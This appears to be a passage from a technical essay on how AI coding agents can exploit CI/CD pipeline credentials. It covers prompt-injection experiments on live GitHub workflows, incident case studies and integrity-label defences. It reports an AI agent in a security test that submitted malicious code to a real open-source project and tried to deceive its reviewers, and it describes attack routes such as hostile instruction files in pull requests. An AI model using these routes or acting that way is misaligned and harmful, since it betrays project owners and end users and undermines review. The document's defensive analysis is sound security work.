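Suppose the owner of R has chosen strict settings. The agent's token can't change workflow files. K belongs to an environment that only the main branch can use. Workflow runs on the agent's pull requests wait for approval, and two people have to approve a merge. The deployment workflow starts whenever the main branch changes, and one of its steps runs `deploy.sh`, a script in R, with access to K.

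The agent edits `deploy.sh` on its own branch and opens a pull request. A developer approves the tests, which pass without K because they don't deploy anything. Two developers read the change, miss the problem and approve the merge. The merge starts the deployment workflow. The workflow file has not changed, the branch is the permitted one, and a trusted person triggered the event, so GitHub supplies K and the agent's script runs with it.

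Every setting worked as intended, and the agent still had all the authority over P that K permits. The settings made the change go through human review, which is valuable, but they did not reduce what the script could do afterwards.

To reduce that, the owner has to make sure that the step holding K doesn't use files the agent can write. GitHub Agentic Workflows makes a similar separation for agents that run inside the pipeline. The agent's job has read-only access by default, and separate jobs with their own narrow permissions make the changes it proposes. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) cautions that this protection does not extend to workflows that give the agent write permission directly, or to a project's custom jobs. A custom job that ran `deploy.sh` with K would recreate the original problem.

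## What experiments and incidents show

The merge that gave `deploy.sh` the key K is a made-up example. The published evidence consists of small experiments, a large survey of workflow files and a few well-documented cases. Most of it is about outsiders who send text or code to a project, so it applies only partly to an agent that can already write to R. It is more useful for determining whether the damage was done with the agent's own access or with the access of the program that ran the agent's artifact.

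### Eighty runs with GPT-5.1

Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools, for reading files, writing files, running shell commands, making web requests and starting a pipeline. The agent ran each of four scenarios ten times without a safeguard and ten times with one, 80 runs in all. Goel counted a run as unsafe if the agent exceeded the scope of its task, for example by reading a secret. Each pair of figures below is out of ten, first without the safeguard and then with it.

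| Scenario | Safeguard | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has a shell it does not need | List of permitted tools | 4, 0 | 7, 6 |
| A project file contains hostile instructions | Filter on what the agent reads | 9, 5 | 10, 10 |
| The agent's commands inherit secrets from their environment | Removing the secrets | 10, 0 | 10, 10 |
| A pipeline script sends secrets out | Policy check | 10, 0 | 10, 10 |

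The last scenario is closest to the R and P example. Goel calls pipelines a form of privilege amplification, because an agent in a tightly restricted container can trigger a workflow that holds production credentials. The policy check stopped every leak without reducing the number of tasks completed, and it shortened the runs.

If the check had made no difference, a split as extreme as this one, ten against none, would occur by chance about once in 92,000 experiments. But ten runs are too few to estimate precisely how often the check fails. By the Wilson method, a standard way to put a range around a proportion, zero failures in ten is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 27.8%. At that rate, a pipeline that ran once a day would leak about twice a week.

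All ten runs also used the same scenario, so they don't show how the check would handle other scripts, and an agent with write access can write as many as it likes. Goel presents the experiment as an illustration and does not use it to estimate how common these failures are.

The third scenario is the most direct test of removing ambient authority. Once the secrets were gone from the environment, the agent's commands could not leak them. In the pipeline scenario, the safeguard inspected what the pipeline was about to do. Goel did not do the equivalent test for a runner, which would have been a pipeline that ran the same script without any secrets.

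### Attacks on live build services

Tests of agents usually replace each tool with a stand-in that returns a simulated answer. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) instead ran real workflows on GitHub, in temporary repositories. It tried eleven attacks, five times each, on five workflows with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, a maker of coding agents. The attacker was always an outsider who could not write to the main branch, and the agent started on the outsider's contribution without waiting for a person to approve the run.

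Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack that Isbarov and colleagues rate as high severity. The most effective artifact was an instruction file, which projects use to tell coding agents about their conventions. If a pull request contains one, the workflow copies it onto the runner with the rest of the proposed change. The agent then loads the file as guidance from the project's owners, even though nobody has merged it yet.

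Isbarov and colleagues used these files to make an agent reveal a credential or overlook a security flaw during its review. Both attacks worked on seven of the nine models they tested, and neither worked on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4. In ten of 14 comparisons among the seven vulnerable models, the attack worked when the text was in the file but failed when it was in the pull request's description. Training a model to distrust pull requests may therefore not help much if its harness presents part of the pull request as the owner's instructions.

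Two attacks on Anthropic's agent also worked in all five runs on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code. The results have some limits:

- Five runs are even fewer than Goel's ten. An attack that failed all five times could still succeed up to 43.4% of the time.
- For Google's agent, Isbarov and colleagues changed the workflow's trigger to `pull_request_target` so that secrets would be available. The attack on Google's API key depends on that change.
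- The affected companies learned of the flaws before publication and may have changed their products since.

Isbarov and colleagues then tested protections against the nine attacks that arrive through a pull request, and checked whether the agent could still handle five ordinary reviews.

| Protection | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary reviews handled (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
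| Not saving the job's token on the runner's disk | 6 | 5 |
| Fewer tools for the agent | 5 | 4 |
| Removing Markdown files from the copied change | 3 | 4 |
| All three | 2 | 4 |
| All three, and only trusted authors | 0 | 3 |

Taking tools away from the agent stopped all four attacks on credentials, but not the four that corrupted a review or one that ran up the project's bill for using the model. A corrupted review does harm when a person or program relies on its verdict, so the attack needs no shell or credential. Isbarov and colleagues also tried limiting the agent to giving advice. The agent could no longer merge a change by itself, but its reviews were just as wrong.

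Isbarov and colleagues also compared their results with three simulated tests, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, using 69 possible attack routes. Fourteen of these routes worked on the live service. AgentDojo missed ten of the 14, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all of them, mainly because the simulations don't reproduce the files and credentials on a real runner. As the researchers point out, nobody designed these tests for build services. Even so, the good scores that TACIT, CaMeL and AgentCap achieved on them are weak evidence about what happens once an agent's work reaches a pipeline.

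### When a script uses a model's answer

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* looks for similar flaws in workflows that people already use. The researchers collected 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories, and every workflow used reusable actions built on language models. Their program starts from text an outsider can write, such as an issue title, and traces whether that text can reach a model and what then uses the model's answer.

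The program flagged 519 workflows. The researchers reviewed each one by hand and judged 496 to be exploitable, or about 3.7% of the full sample. Of these, 343 were previously unknown. The researchers mostly read the workflows rather than attacking them, so some might prove hard to exploit in practice. They also checked 400 alerts that only other tools had raised and found 13 real flaws that the program had missed. By the time of writing, maintainers had responded to 26 reports and had accepted or fixed 24 of them.

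In 419 of the 496 cases (84.5%), the outsider influenced a later script through the model's answer. Most of the workflows (393) used an action called `ai-inference`, which the researchers don't classify as an agent. Actions of this kind typically just return text, which a script then uses to, for example, edit an issue with the workflow's token.

This is a very clear example of authority without permission. Removing the model's ambient authority would achieve almost nothing, since it had hardly any. The researchers recommend that scripts accept only answers of a fixed form, such as a label from an approved list. In Miller's terms, this shrinks the behaviour-based bound on authority, as with the runner that chooses among three fixed deployments.

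Many projects do not effectively control who can start the model. The study found a route from outside text to a model or script in 881 workflows, and only 362 of these (41.1%) had an effective check on who could use it. Only 21 of 1,033 reusable actions offered a setting for this.

The same study mentions a case at Cline in which the effect spread further. Text in an issue influenced an agent in one workflow. The shared build cache carried the effect to a release workflow that could publish packages, and an unauthorised release followed.

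### An AI-written repair at Snowflake

Snowflake, a data company, has a public repository with a workflow that sends new GitHub issues to Jira, a program for tracking work. The runner held a Jira credential for this job. On June 18, 2026, a commit changed how the workflow handled an issue's title. The commit listed Copilot Autofix, GitHub's AI tool for suggesting repairs, as a co-author. The workflow had previously treated the title purely as text, but after the change it could execute part of the title as commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue.

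*Wiz Red Agent Finds Its Way Into Snowflake’s Internal Jira* (Nagli, 2026) describes how the security company Wiz found the flaw five days later with its own AI agent. The agent obtained the Jira credential, which allowed it to read Snowflake's engineering, security compliance and bug bounty records. Snowflake repaired the workflow and replaced the credential the same day. Snowflake's logs showed that only Wiz had used the access.

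Wiz sells security products, so its emphasis on how quickly its agent found the flaw is partly advertising, but anyone can inspect the faulty change in a public repository. It is less clear how much of the change came from Autofix and how much from the person who worked with it. The workflow file could expose the credential without either of them intending harm.

### Settings files in Kiro

Kiro, Amazon's code editor, has a built-in agent. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), the agent's file-writing tool could change settings files that the editor executes when someone opens a folder. If the agent followed hostile instructions, an attacker could use such a file to run commands on the developer's computer. AWS fixed the flaw in version 0.11 and offered no workaround for earlier versions.

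AWS credits Cymulate, a security company, with helping to disclose the flaw. Cymulate's *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* describes related weaknesses in products from several vendors. AWS reports a flaw in its product, not an attack on a customer.

### A test that reached a real project

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well agents could break into simulated company networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse for hacking.

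In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to myNetwork, an open-source project unconnected to the test, wrongly believing this would help it complete the exercise. If the project had accepted the change, its release workflow would have put the code into the installers that users download, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The agent also tried to deceive the people reviewing the change.

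SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student, Sinan Can Demir, warned the project's developer that the code was malicious. The developer then closed the pull request, which stopped the attack. Demir also found an issue that the agent had posted on another of the developer's projects, with hidden instructions for the developer's own coding agent. The issue targeted a different source of authority, which was whatever access the developer had given the coding agent.

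AISI found no evidence that the incident caused harm and urges caution in interpreting it. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single connected series by one agent, so they are not 19 independent failures. Faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to think it could not solve the exercise within the rules, but it also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI does not yet know whether or when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

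No hostile text had misled this agent, and nobody had told it to attack the project, so this was not prompt injection.

### Stolen write access

The "wfx" campaign began on November 10, 2026. According to StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom*, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to add a program to repositories, and GitHub Actions ran it with access to the pipeline's secrets and cloud credentials. The attackers did not exploit a bug in GitHub Actions. As far as anyone has reported, no AI agent took part.

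Some copies were in workflow files, and others were in ordinary scripts that the pipelines already ran. GitHub's special permission for editing workflow files does not protect those scripts. The program also tried to keep its access to cloud accounts after their owners had replaced the stolen credentials, so its effects could continue even after the copies were deleted and the credentials stopped working.

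StepSecurity traced some of the stolen tokens to an app from Fly.io, a hosting company, though most of the activity used other credentials. Users who connected their GitHub accounts to the app let it act for them, with write access to repository contents, GitHub Actions and pull requests. StepSecurity found no evidence that anyone had broken into Fly.io's systems.

Reports of the campaign's size vary because they count different things. StepSecurity found more than 63,000 pull requests from the attackers, but these only tested access and did not contain the program. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* gives figures from the security company Aikido: 4,837 compromised accounts, 61,764 repositories probed and at least 1,835 affected. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) also reports that the program ran in more than 1,800 repositories, about 3% of those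 probed. According to StepSecurity, the attackers added the program only where the token's permissions and the repository's setup would let it run.

### Whose ambient authority mattered

Would the effect in each case still have been possible if each agent had held only the capabilities its task required? Would it still have been possible if each runner had instead given the programs it ran only the access their jobs required? The answers below are analysis based on the published accounts, whose writers did not ask these questions. Somebody happened to discover and publish these four cases, so they can't show how common each pattern is.

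| Case | Artifact and the authority it met | Would removing the agent's ambient authority have prevented the effect? | Would removing the runner's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake | Workflow file; Jira credential | No | Mostly |
| Kiro | Settings file; developer's account | Probably not | Mostly |
| Mythos 5 | Proposed code; release workflow, then users' computers (never reached) | Yes | Not the release, but it would have limited the harm |
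| wfx | Workflow files and scripts; pipeline secrets and cloud credentials | No agent involved | Partly |

At Snowflake, Autofix only had to propose a change to a file. The workflow supplied the credential later, so restricting Autofix further would have made no difference. The job needed Jira access only to create issues, but its credential belonged to an account that could also read records across the company. With a credential limited to creating issues, an attacker could have filed false issues but could not have read those records.

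Kiro's agent needed to edit the project, which contained the settings file, so restricting the agent to the project would not have fixed the flaw. A narrower capability that excluded files the editor executes would have fixed it, provided the list of those files was complete. Alternatively, if the editor had run those files with access only to the project, a hostile command could have damaged little beyond what the agent could already edit.

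AISI gave the Mythos 5 agent internet access so that it could download tools, but a connection to a few download sites would probably have been enough. Without the wider connection, the agent could not have contacted myNetwork. AISI now plans finer controls on its agents' network access.

But myNetwork's developer had no control over AISI's agent. A project that accepts changes from strangers can restrict only its own runner. Here that would not have prevented the release, because the workflow needed permission to publish installers and would have needed no other permission to publish a malicious one. On users' computers, a desktop like CapDesk would have limited what the installed program could access. In practice, the protection came from people reading the code. AISI observes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

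The wfx attackers were in nearly the same position as the agent in the example, with write access to R but without K. Any other access they had was irrelevant. On the runner's side, tying each secret to a reviewed workflow file would have stopped the new workflows but not the changed scripts.

An earlier campaign comes closer to testing how much the runner matters. *Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes attackers who, since September 15, 2026, had used stolen tokens to add the same kind of secret-stealing workflow to every repository they could reach. McCarthy and Ramati recovered more than 13,500 of the attackers' branches, from more than 850 accounts. A recent GitHub control blocked the attack in public repositories, but the attack succeeded in some private ones. The attackers had write access to both, and the difference came from how the build service handled the workflow file.

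Private repositories may differ from public ones in other ways, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. The safeguard may be GitHub's hold on suspicious runs, which also covers only public repositories. If so, it works by detecting dangerous workflows and does not change what any other workflow can access.

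## Limiting an artifact by where it came from

At Snowflake, the runner gave its Jira credential to a workflow without checking who had last changed the workflow's file. A runner could instead check where a file came from and withhold K from anything the agent wrote. This is the strictest of the three policies for K, and it gives loaded code no more access than its author had.

To follow that policy, the runner needs a record of who influenced each file. An integrity label is a mark on data or code that records how far to trust its origin. Rules for using such labels date from the 1970s, and they can protect P without anyone analysing the agent's script. Strict use of the rules would also keep all the agent's work off P, so practical versions allow exceptions. Most of the remaining risk comes from those exceptions.

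### Biba's integrity levels

Kenneth Biba, of the American research organisation MITRE, proposed the best-known rules. Every program s and every object o has an integrity level, written i(s) or i(o), and a higher level means more trustworthy. Under the strict rule:

- s may read o only if i(o) ≥ i(s).
- s may write o only if i(s) ≥ i(o).
- s may call another program t only if i(s) ≥ i(t).

Suppose the agent and everything it writes have level 1, while P has level 2. The runner needs level 2 to write to P, but a program at level 2 can't read the agent's files. This protects P, but it also prevents the agent's work from ever reaching P.

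Biba's low-water-mark rule is more flexible. A program may read anything, but reading something less trustworthy lowers its own level:

- After s reads o, i(s) becomes min(i(s), i(o)).
- s may write o only if i(s) ≥ i(o).

If each file in R has its own level, a deployment goes like this:

1. The runner starts at level 2, so it may use K to change P.
2. It reads a workflow file that the owner wrote, at level 2. Its level stays at min(2, 2) = 2.
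3. It reads `deploy.sh`, which the agent has changed. Its level falls to min(2, 1) = 1.
4. It tries to write to P. Since 1 < 2, the system refuses.

The refusal has to happen where the runner can't bypass it. If the runner already has a copy of K, the agent's script might send K to another machine. A safer design keeps K in a small separate program that checks the runner's level before each use.

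The low-water-mark rule applies whether the runner executes a file or just looks up a directory name in it, so it covers the settings file, which the argument about endowments does not. But it also blocks a runner that copies the text of one page to a fixed place, even if the owner wanted the agent to write that text.

Biba also described a looser rule that drops the limit on reading and relies on programs to handle untrustworthy input properly. Ordinary build services work roughly this way, although many of the programs they run were never written to handle such input.

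### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

In their 1987 paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, David Clark and David Wilson took their security rules from accounting, where the usual worry is that someone will change the books improperly. In their scheme, people can change important data only by running procedures that someone has checked and certified to keep valid data valid.

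The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data. Whoever certifies a procedure may not also run it. A procedure that accepts untrusted input must either turn it into valid data or reject it.

For P, the owner could certify a procedure that accepts plain text from the agent, checks its format and publishes it on one page. This is the forwarder from the discussion of least authority, with a named person responsible for checking the forwarder. Nobody could usefully certify a runner that executes whatever script it finds in R, because each new script makes the runner behave like a new procedure. Someone would have to certify each version of the script instead.

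### Code that has already finished

Java and Microsoft's .NET platform used a related rule, called stack inspection, for programs that mix trusted and untrusted code. The system records unfinished calls between pieces of code in a list called the stack, and a program may do only what every piece of code on the stack has the right to do. So if the agent's script calls a deployment function directly, the function can't use K.

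Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control based on Execution History*, point out a gap in stack inspection. If the runner calls the agent's script, waits for it to finish and then calls the deployment function, the script is no longer on the stack. It may still have changed a value that the deployment function uses.

Their alternative counts all the code that has run. Each piece of code x has fixed rights S(x), which normally depend on its origin. The running program has current rights C, and whenever x runs, C becomes C ∩ S(x). Suppose the runner's own code has rights to R and K, and the script has the agent's right to R:

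- At the start, C = {R, K}.
- After the script runs, C = {R, K} ∩ {R} = {R}.
- When the deployment function runs, C = {R} ∩ {R, K} = {R}, so K is unavailable.

Here is how the rules compare in four situations:

| Before the runner tries to use K | Stack inspection | Execution history | Low-water-mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has read and run only trusted files | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| It has read a setting the agent wrote | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
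| It has run the agent's script, which has finished | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| The agent's script is calling the deployment function | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The execution-history rule does not block the setting because none of the agent's code ran inside the runner. Abadi and Fournet considered full tracking of information too restrictive for general use.

Even their rule can be too restrictive. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann describe it as safe but say that it may block properly authorised code. For example, the runner would lose K by running a harmless script that only prints the time. Abadi and Fournet therefore let code explicitly restore rights, up to its own fixed limit. A trusted deployment function could check the script's output and then restore K. How well this protects P depends on the check. Abadi and Fournet had not yet built the full design into .NET, so their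 paper gives little idea of its overhead in practice.

### Whether capabilities can enforce one-way flow

Biba's rules let trusted programs influence untrusted ones, but not the reverse. Rules for military secrets also work in one direction, letting "secret" users send information to "top secret" users, who may send nothing back. In 1984 Earl Boebert argued that an unmodified capability machine could not enforce the military rule, and other researchers cited the argument for two decades.

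Miller and Shapiro retell it with two programs, Q at the secret level and Bond at top secret:

1. Q has a channel for sending messages up to Bond.
2. Q sends a capability through it, for example one that lets its holder write to a file Q can read.
3. Bond uses the capability to write top-secret information into that file.

Every step obeys the rules of a capability system. Q held the capability, and it had a permitted channel to Bond.

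Miller and Shapiro reply with a program they call a data diode, after the electronic part that lets current through in one direction. The program stores a single whole number and rejects anything else, so a capability can't get through. Cassie, who sets up the arrangement, gives Q a reference that can only write the number and gives Bond one that can only read it. Miller and Shapiro also point to KeySafe, a detailed design for enforcing the military rule on KeyKOS.

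The two sides used different bounds. There is a path from Q through the diode to Bond, so an analysis based only on who holds references supports Boebert, as Miller and Shapiro acknowledge, while one that includes the diode's code supports Miller and Shapiro. They therefore disagree largely about whether adding a diode counts as modifying the machine. Boebert later called the 1984 paper "no more than an offhand remark".

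The reply relies on trusted intermediaries. The diode has to behave as its code describes, which is easy to check because the code is only a few lines long. Cassie must also start Q and Bond herself, through a factory she trusts. The reply covers only overt channels.

In the example with P, R already works somewhat like a diode, because it holds only data and cannot carry K back to the agent. This doesn't protect P from a harmful script, which is also data. Even a diode that accepts only whole numbers could carry a script, one character at a time.

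To enforce Biba's strict rule, the owner would have to reverse the diode, so that the runner could send test results to the agent but receive nothing from it. For the agent's work to reach P, some program between them has to examine what passes through or where it came from. A capability system can ensure that K is used only through that program, but it can't determine which scripts are acceptable.

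### Labels that stay on files

CaMeL's tags disappear when an agent saves a value in an ordinary file. Two experimental operating-system designs, HiStar (2006) and Flume (2007), keep labels on files as well as on running programs, so a runner that opened the agent's script a week later would still be subject to the label.

Flume represents integrity as a set of tags. Suppose the tag v means that R's maintainers have vetted something, and let I(x) be the set of tags on x. Without special rights, information may flow from x to y only if I(y) ⊆ I(x). The runner has v, and P accepts changes only from programs with v.

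The agent's script has no tags. Since {v} is not a subset of the empty set, the runner can't read the script while holding v. It may give up v to read the script, but then it can't change P. To put v on the script, a program needs the right v⁺, which the tag's creator controls. Flume calls these rights capabilities, and v⁺ is the power to endorse.

Neither design requires every program to handle labels. HiStar, for example, can run an untrusted virus scanner on private files, relying on its kernel and a wrapper of about 110 lines to keep the scanner from leaking them. HiStar is a new operating system, while Flume runs on Linux.

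Adapting the wiki program MoinMoin to Flume required changing about 2% of MoinMoin's code. Reading pages became 43% slower and writing them 34% slower, mostly because Flume checked operations in a separate program outside the kernel. An owner might accept this slowdown for a deployment service, which spends much of its time waiting.

A harder problem is that a project's files rarely stay on one machine. When the agent pushes its script to GitHub, the operating system's label does not go with it. Git records an author for each change, but whoever makes the change supplies that text. GitHub also records which account pushed the change, but as the wfx campaign showed, someone other than the account's owner may control it.

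### What FIDES costs in completed tasks

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, applies integrity labels to an agent's own decisions (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). It labels each piece of data T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and anything that combines the two gets U. The context, which is all the text the model has read so far, therefore becomes U once it includes any untrusted data. The main policy allows a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if the agent chose it in a trusted context.

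With a basic agent, this is the low-water-mark rule, and reading one untrusted email can stop the agent from doing much for the rest of the task. FIDES reduces this problem by storing untrusted results in variables that the model can pass to tools without reading. As in CaMeL, a separate model with no tools can extract facts from these variables. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES also lets the main model read an untrusted variable and take on its lower label.

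Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

By the researchers' count, 152 injections succeeded against the basic agent without the checks, and none succeeded against either agent with them. But FIDES completed about 50% of the tasks, averaged over the four groups, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 percentage points to 16. Both models are old now, so agents using current ones may well lose fewer tasks to the checks.

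A better model won't recover all of the loss, because many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. Coding agents do this constantly when they read a bug report or a project's documentation and then change the code.

FIDES can make a limited exception by restricting the form of an answer. If the separate model may only return yes or no, the untrusted text can pass at most one bit to the main model, and a policy may allow that. The runner that chooses among three fixed deployments is limited in a similar way. The danger depends on what the choice controls, since one bit is enough to decide whether to release a faulty version.

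### Planning around the labels

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that it is unfair to judge systems like FIDES by completion rates alone. Real agents without labels usually ask a person before every consequential action, so part of the benefit of labels is that the agent can ask less often. They built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES and told the model about the policies, so that it could avoid reading untrusted text when it didn't need to.

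With the model o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that had to ask before every consequential action. On WASP, a set of tests for browser agents, PRUDENTIA stopped every attack and never had to ask. The user's tasks in WASP were to post a comment or vote for a post, and the agent could do both without reading what strangers had written.

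*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses more detailed integrity labels, which list the sources that influenced the data. Unlike CaMeL's quarantined model, a subordinate agent that has read an untrusted page can still use tools that accept data from that source.

Labels still tend to spread until they restrict nearly everything, a problem known as label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it in groups of 5 to 20 agents, without language models. Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly instead of through intermediaries, and when a few agents held all the sensitive tools. Adding agents also helped, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement fully prevented label creep. The simulation tracked secrecy labels, but low-integrity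 labels should spread in much the same way if every agent keeps the lowest integrity level it has encountered.

A more basic limitation for P is that FIDES and PRUDENTIA trust the user and the planning model. If the model has an aim of its own, a harmful script it writes in a trusted context gets the label T. To protect P from such an agent, the owner would have to label everything the model writes as untrusted, including its ordinary work, and then decide what to endorse.

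### What signatures and build records prove

Software projects record where files came from in ways that still work after a file is copied to another machine. A digital signature shows that someone with a particular key signed the file's exact bytes. Provenance is a signed record of how a build service produced a file, including which source files and build instructions it used.

in-toto is a format for checking a whole series of such steps. A project writes a layout that lists the steps, who may perform each one, and what files should go in and come out. A program then compares the records with the layout. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, describes how it relates to GitHub's attestations, which record the workflow, commit and event behind a build, and to Sigstore, a system for signing software.

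SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a build's provenance can be trusted. Level 1 requires that provenance exist, and level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it. Level 3 requires the service to isolate builds from one another and to keep the signing key away from the project's own build steps. A script written by the agent could then neither forge the record nor put altered files in a cache that another build uses. This isolation would have helped with the shared cache at Cline.

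These methods would expose an attacker who replaced a finished program after the build, but not the agent's change to `deploy.sh`, because the agent pushed it from its own account, two developers approved it, and the usual service ran the usual workflow. Every signature would be valid, and the provenance would correctly identify the commit that contained the harmful script.

The records are still useful as labels. A gate in front of K could refuse any file that lacks provenance from the right service or that includes an unapproved change by the agent. After an incident, the records would also help the owner find everything the agent's commit went into.

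### Approving every file that matters

A fingerprint of one file's contents ties an approval to that file, but a run usually reads other files too. A deployment workflow might run a script that reads a settings file, and the script and settings file can both change while the workflow file stays the same.

In October 2026, Hossen proposed a more complete record. Hossen defines a run's authority set, A, as the files in the repository that the run is configured to read, including the file the person approved and every local file it leads to. If S is the set of files that the approval covers, the approval is sound if A ⊆ S and exact if S = A.

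A gate computes one fingerprint from the names and contents of all the files in S, and computes it again before the run. If the two fingerprints differ, the gate requires a new approval. If a tool loads everything in a directory, the approval must also cover the directory's list of files, so that adding a file changes the fingerprint.

Hossen examined 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories and found that 542 changed at least one file in the authority set. In 296 of these (54.6%), the approved file stayed the same, so a check on that file alone would have missed them. All of them were ordinary development changes. The percentage is uncertain because one repository contributed 130 of the 296, and Hossen's 95% interval runs from 35.6% to 70.6%.

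Full coverage would require a new approval for about one commit in ten. A simpler method, which Hossen recommends wherever possible, is to approve one commit and run exactly that commit. This method can't support a standing approval, because any later change to the repository would end the approval, even one unrelated to the deployment.

Working out what belongs in A is the difficult part. Hossen audited 30 candidate sets by hand and could not complete seven of them. Two coding agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code, covered all the necessary files in 59 of 62 runs. But for one deployment that used Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from text files, they produced five different sets in 16 runs, and two of those runs left out every Terraform file.

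Hossen therefore advises treating an agent's list as a suggestion. The gate should compute the fingerprint itself and get the list from a source it can check, such as the deployment tool's own record of what it read or a list that people have reviewed. This advice matters even more if the owner wants protection from the agent itself. The record covers only files in the repository, so packages, reusable actions and cloud settings need other controls.

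Authority-set integrity would stop the agent from changing `deploy.sh` after the approval. But in the merge that followed every rule, the harmful change was already there when the two developers gave their approval, so the fingerprint would have matched.

### Endorsing the agent's work

Endorsement is a decision, by review or test, to trust an artifact more than its origin alone would warrant. In the example with Biba's levels, it raises `deploy.sh` from 1 to 2, and in Flume it adds the tag v. GitHub's approval rules work similarly. An owner who uses a coding agent wants some of its work to run with access that the agent lacks, and so intends some indirect effect on P. A label can't separate the intended effects from harmful ones, since both come from the agent.

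In PRUDENTIA, Kolluri and colleagues let the agent ask the user to endorse a whole email at once. If the email lists ten jobs that each need a consequential action, the user makes one decision instead of ten. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 human decisions across its completed tasks, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, though it completed slightly fewer tasks. But a broad endorsement is riskier, because if the user overlooks a hostile line in the email, the endorsement also covers everything the agent does as a result of that line.

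Kolluri and colleagues counted how often a person would have to decide, and assumed that the person would stop any attack. They warn that frequent requests cause confirmation fatigue, in which people start approving without reading. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites Li and colleagues, who showed that people rarely notice when someone uses a compromised agent to deceive them. It also cites a finding that displays designed to help people find errors faster can give them false confidence.

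Code reviewers also miss many flaws. In a 2013 study, Edmundson and colleagues, who included two of Joe-E's designers, hired 30 developers to look for security flaws in a small web application. None found all the known flaws, and more experienced developers did not necessarily do better. These developers knew to look for flaws, while a colleague approving a routine change might not be looking for any. A flaw that its author had tried to hide would probably also be harder to find than the accidental mistakes in this application.

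Replacing the human reviewer with a model doesn't clearly help. Isbarov and colleagues misled most of the models they tested as reviewers. An agent reviewing another agent's work reads text that the other agent wrote, so it is exposed to the same kind of attack.

Tests are more consistent than people, but they check only what somebody thought to test. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) took agents' solutions that had passed the tests in the SWE-bench benchmark and ran the projects' full sets of tests on them, and 7.8% failed. The tests of `deploy.sh` in the example never use K, so they reveal little about what the script does with it. A script could also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

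An agent with its own aim might get several attempts. If reviewers catch 90% of harmful changes and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This estimate is too pessimistic for obvious attacks, because the owner would presumably stop using the agent after catching one. It is more realistic for changes that look like honest mistakes, because developers usually correct those and keep using the agent.

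The owner can make the reviewers' job easier by asking them to endorse less. If a certified procedure publishes only plain text on one page of P, a reviewer has to read that text, and an error can be embarrassing but doesn't affect the rest of the server. To endorse a new `deploy.sh`, the reviewer has to consider every file the script reads and everything K permits.
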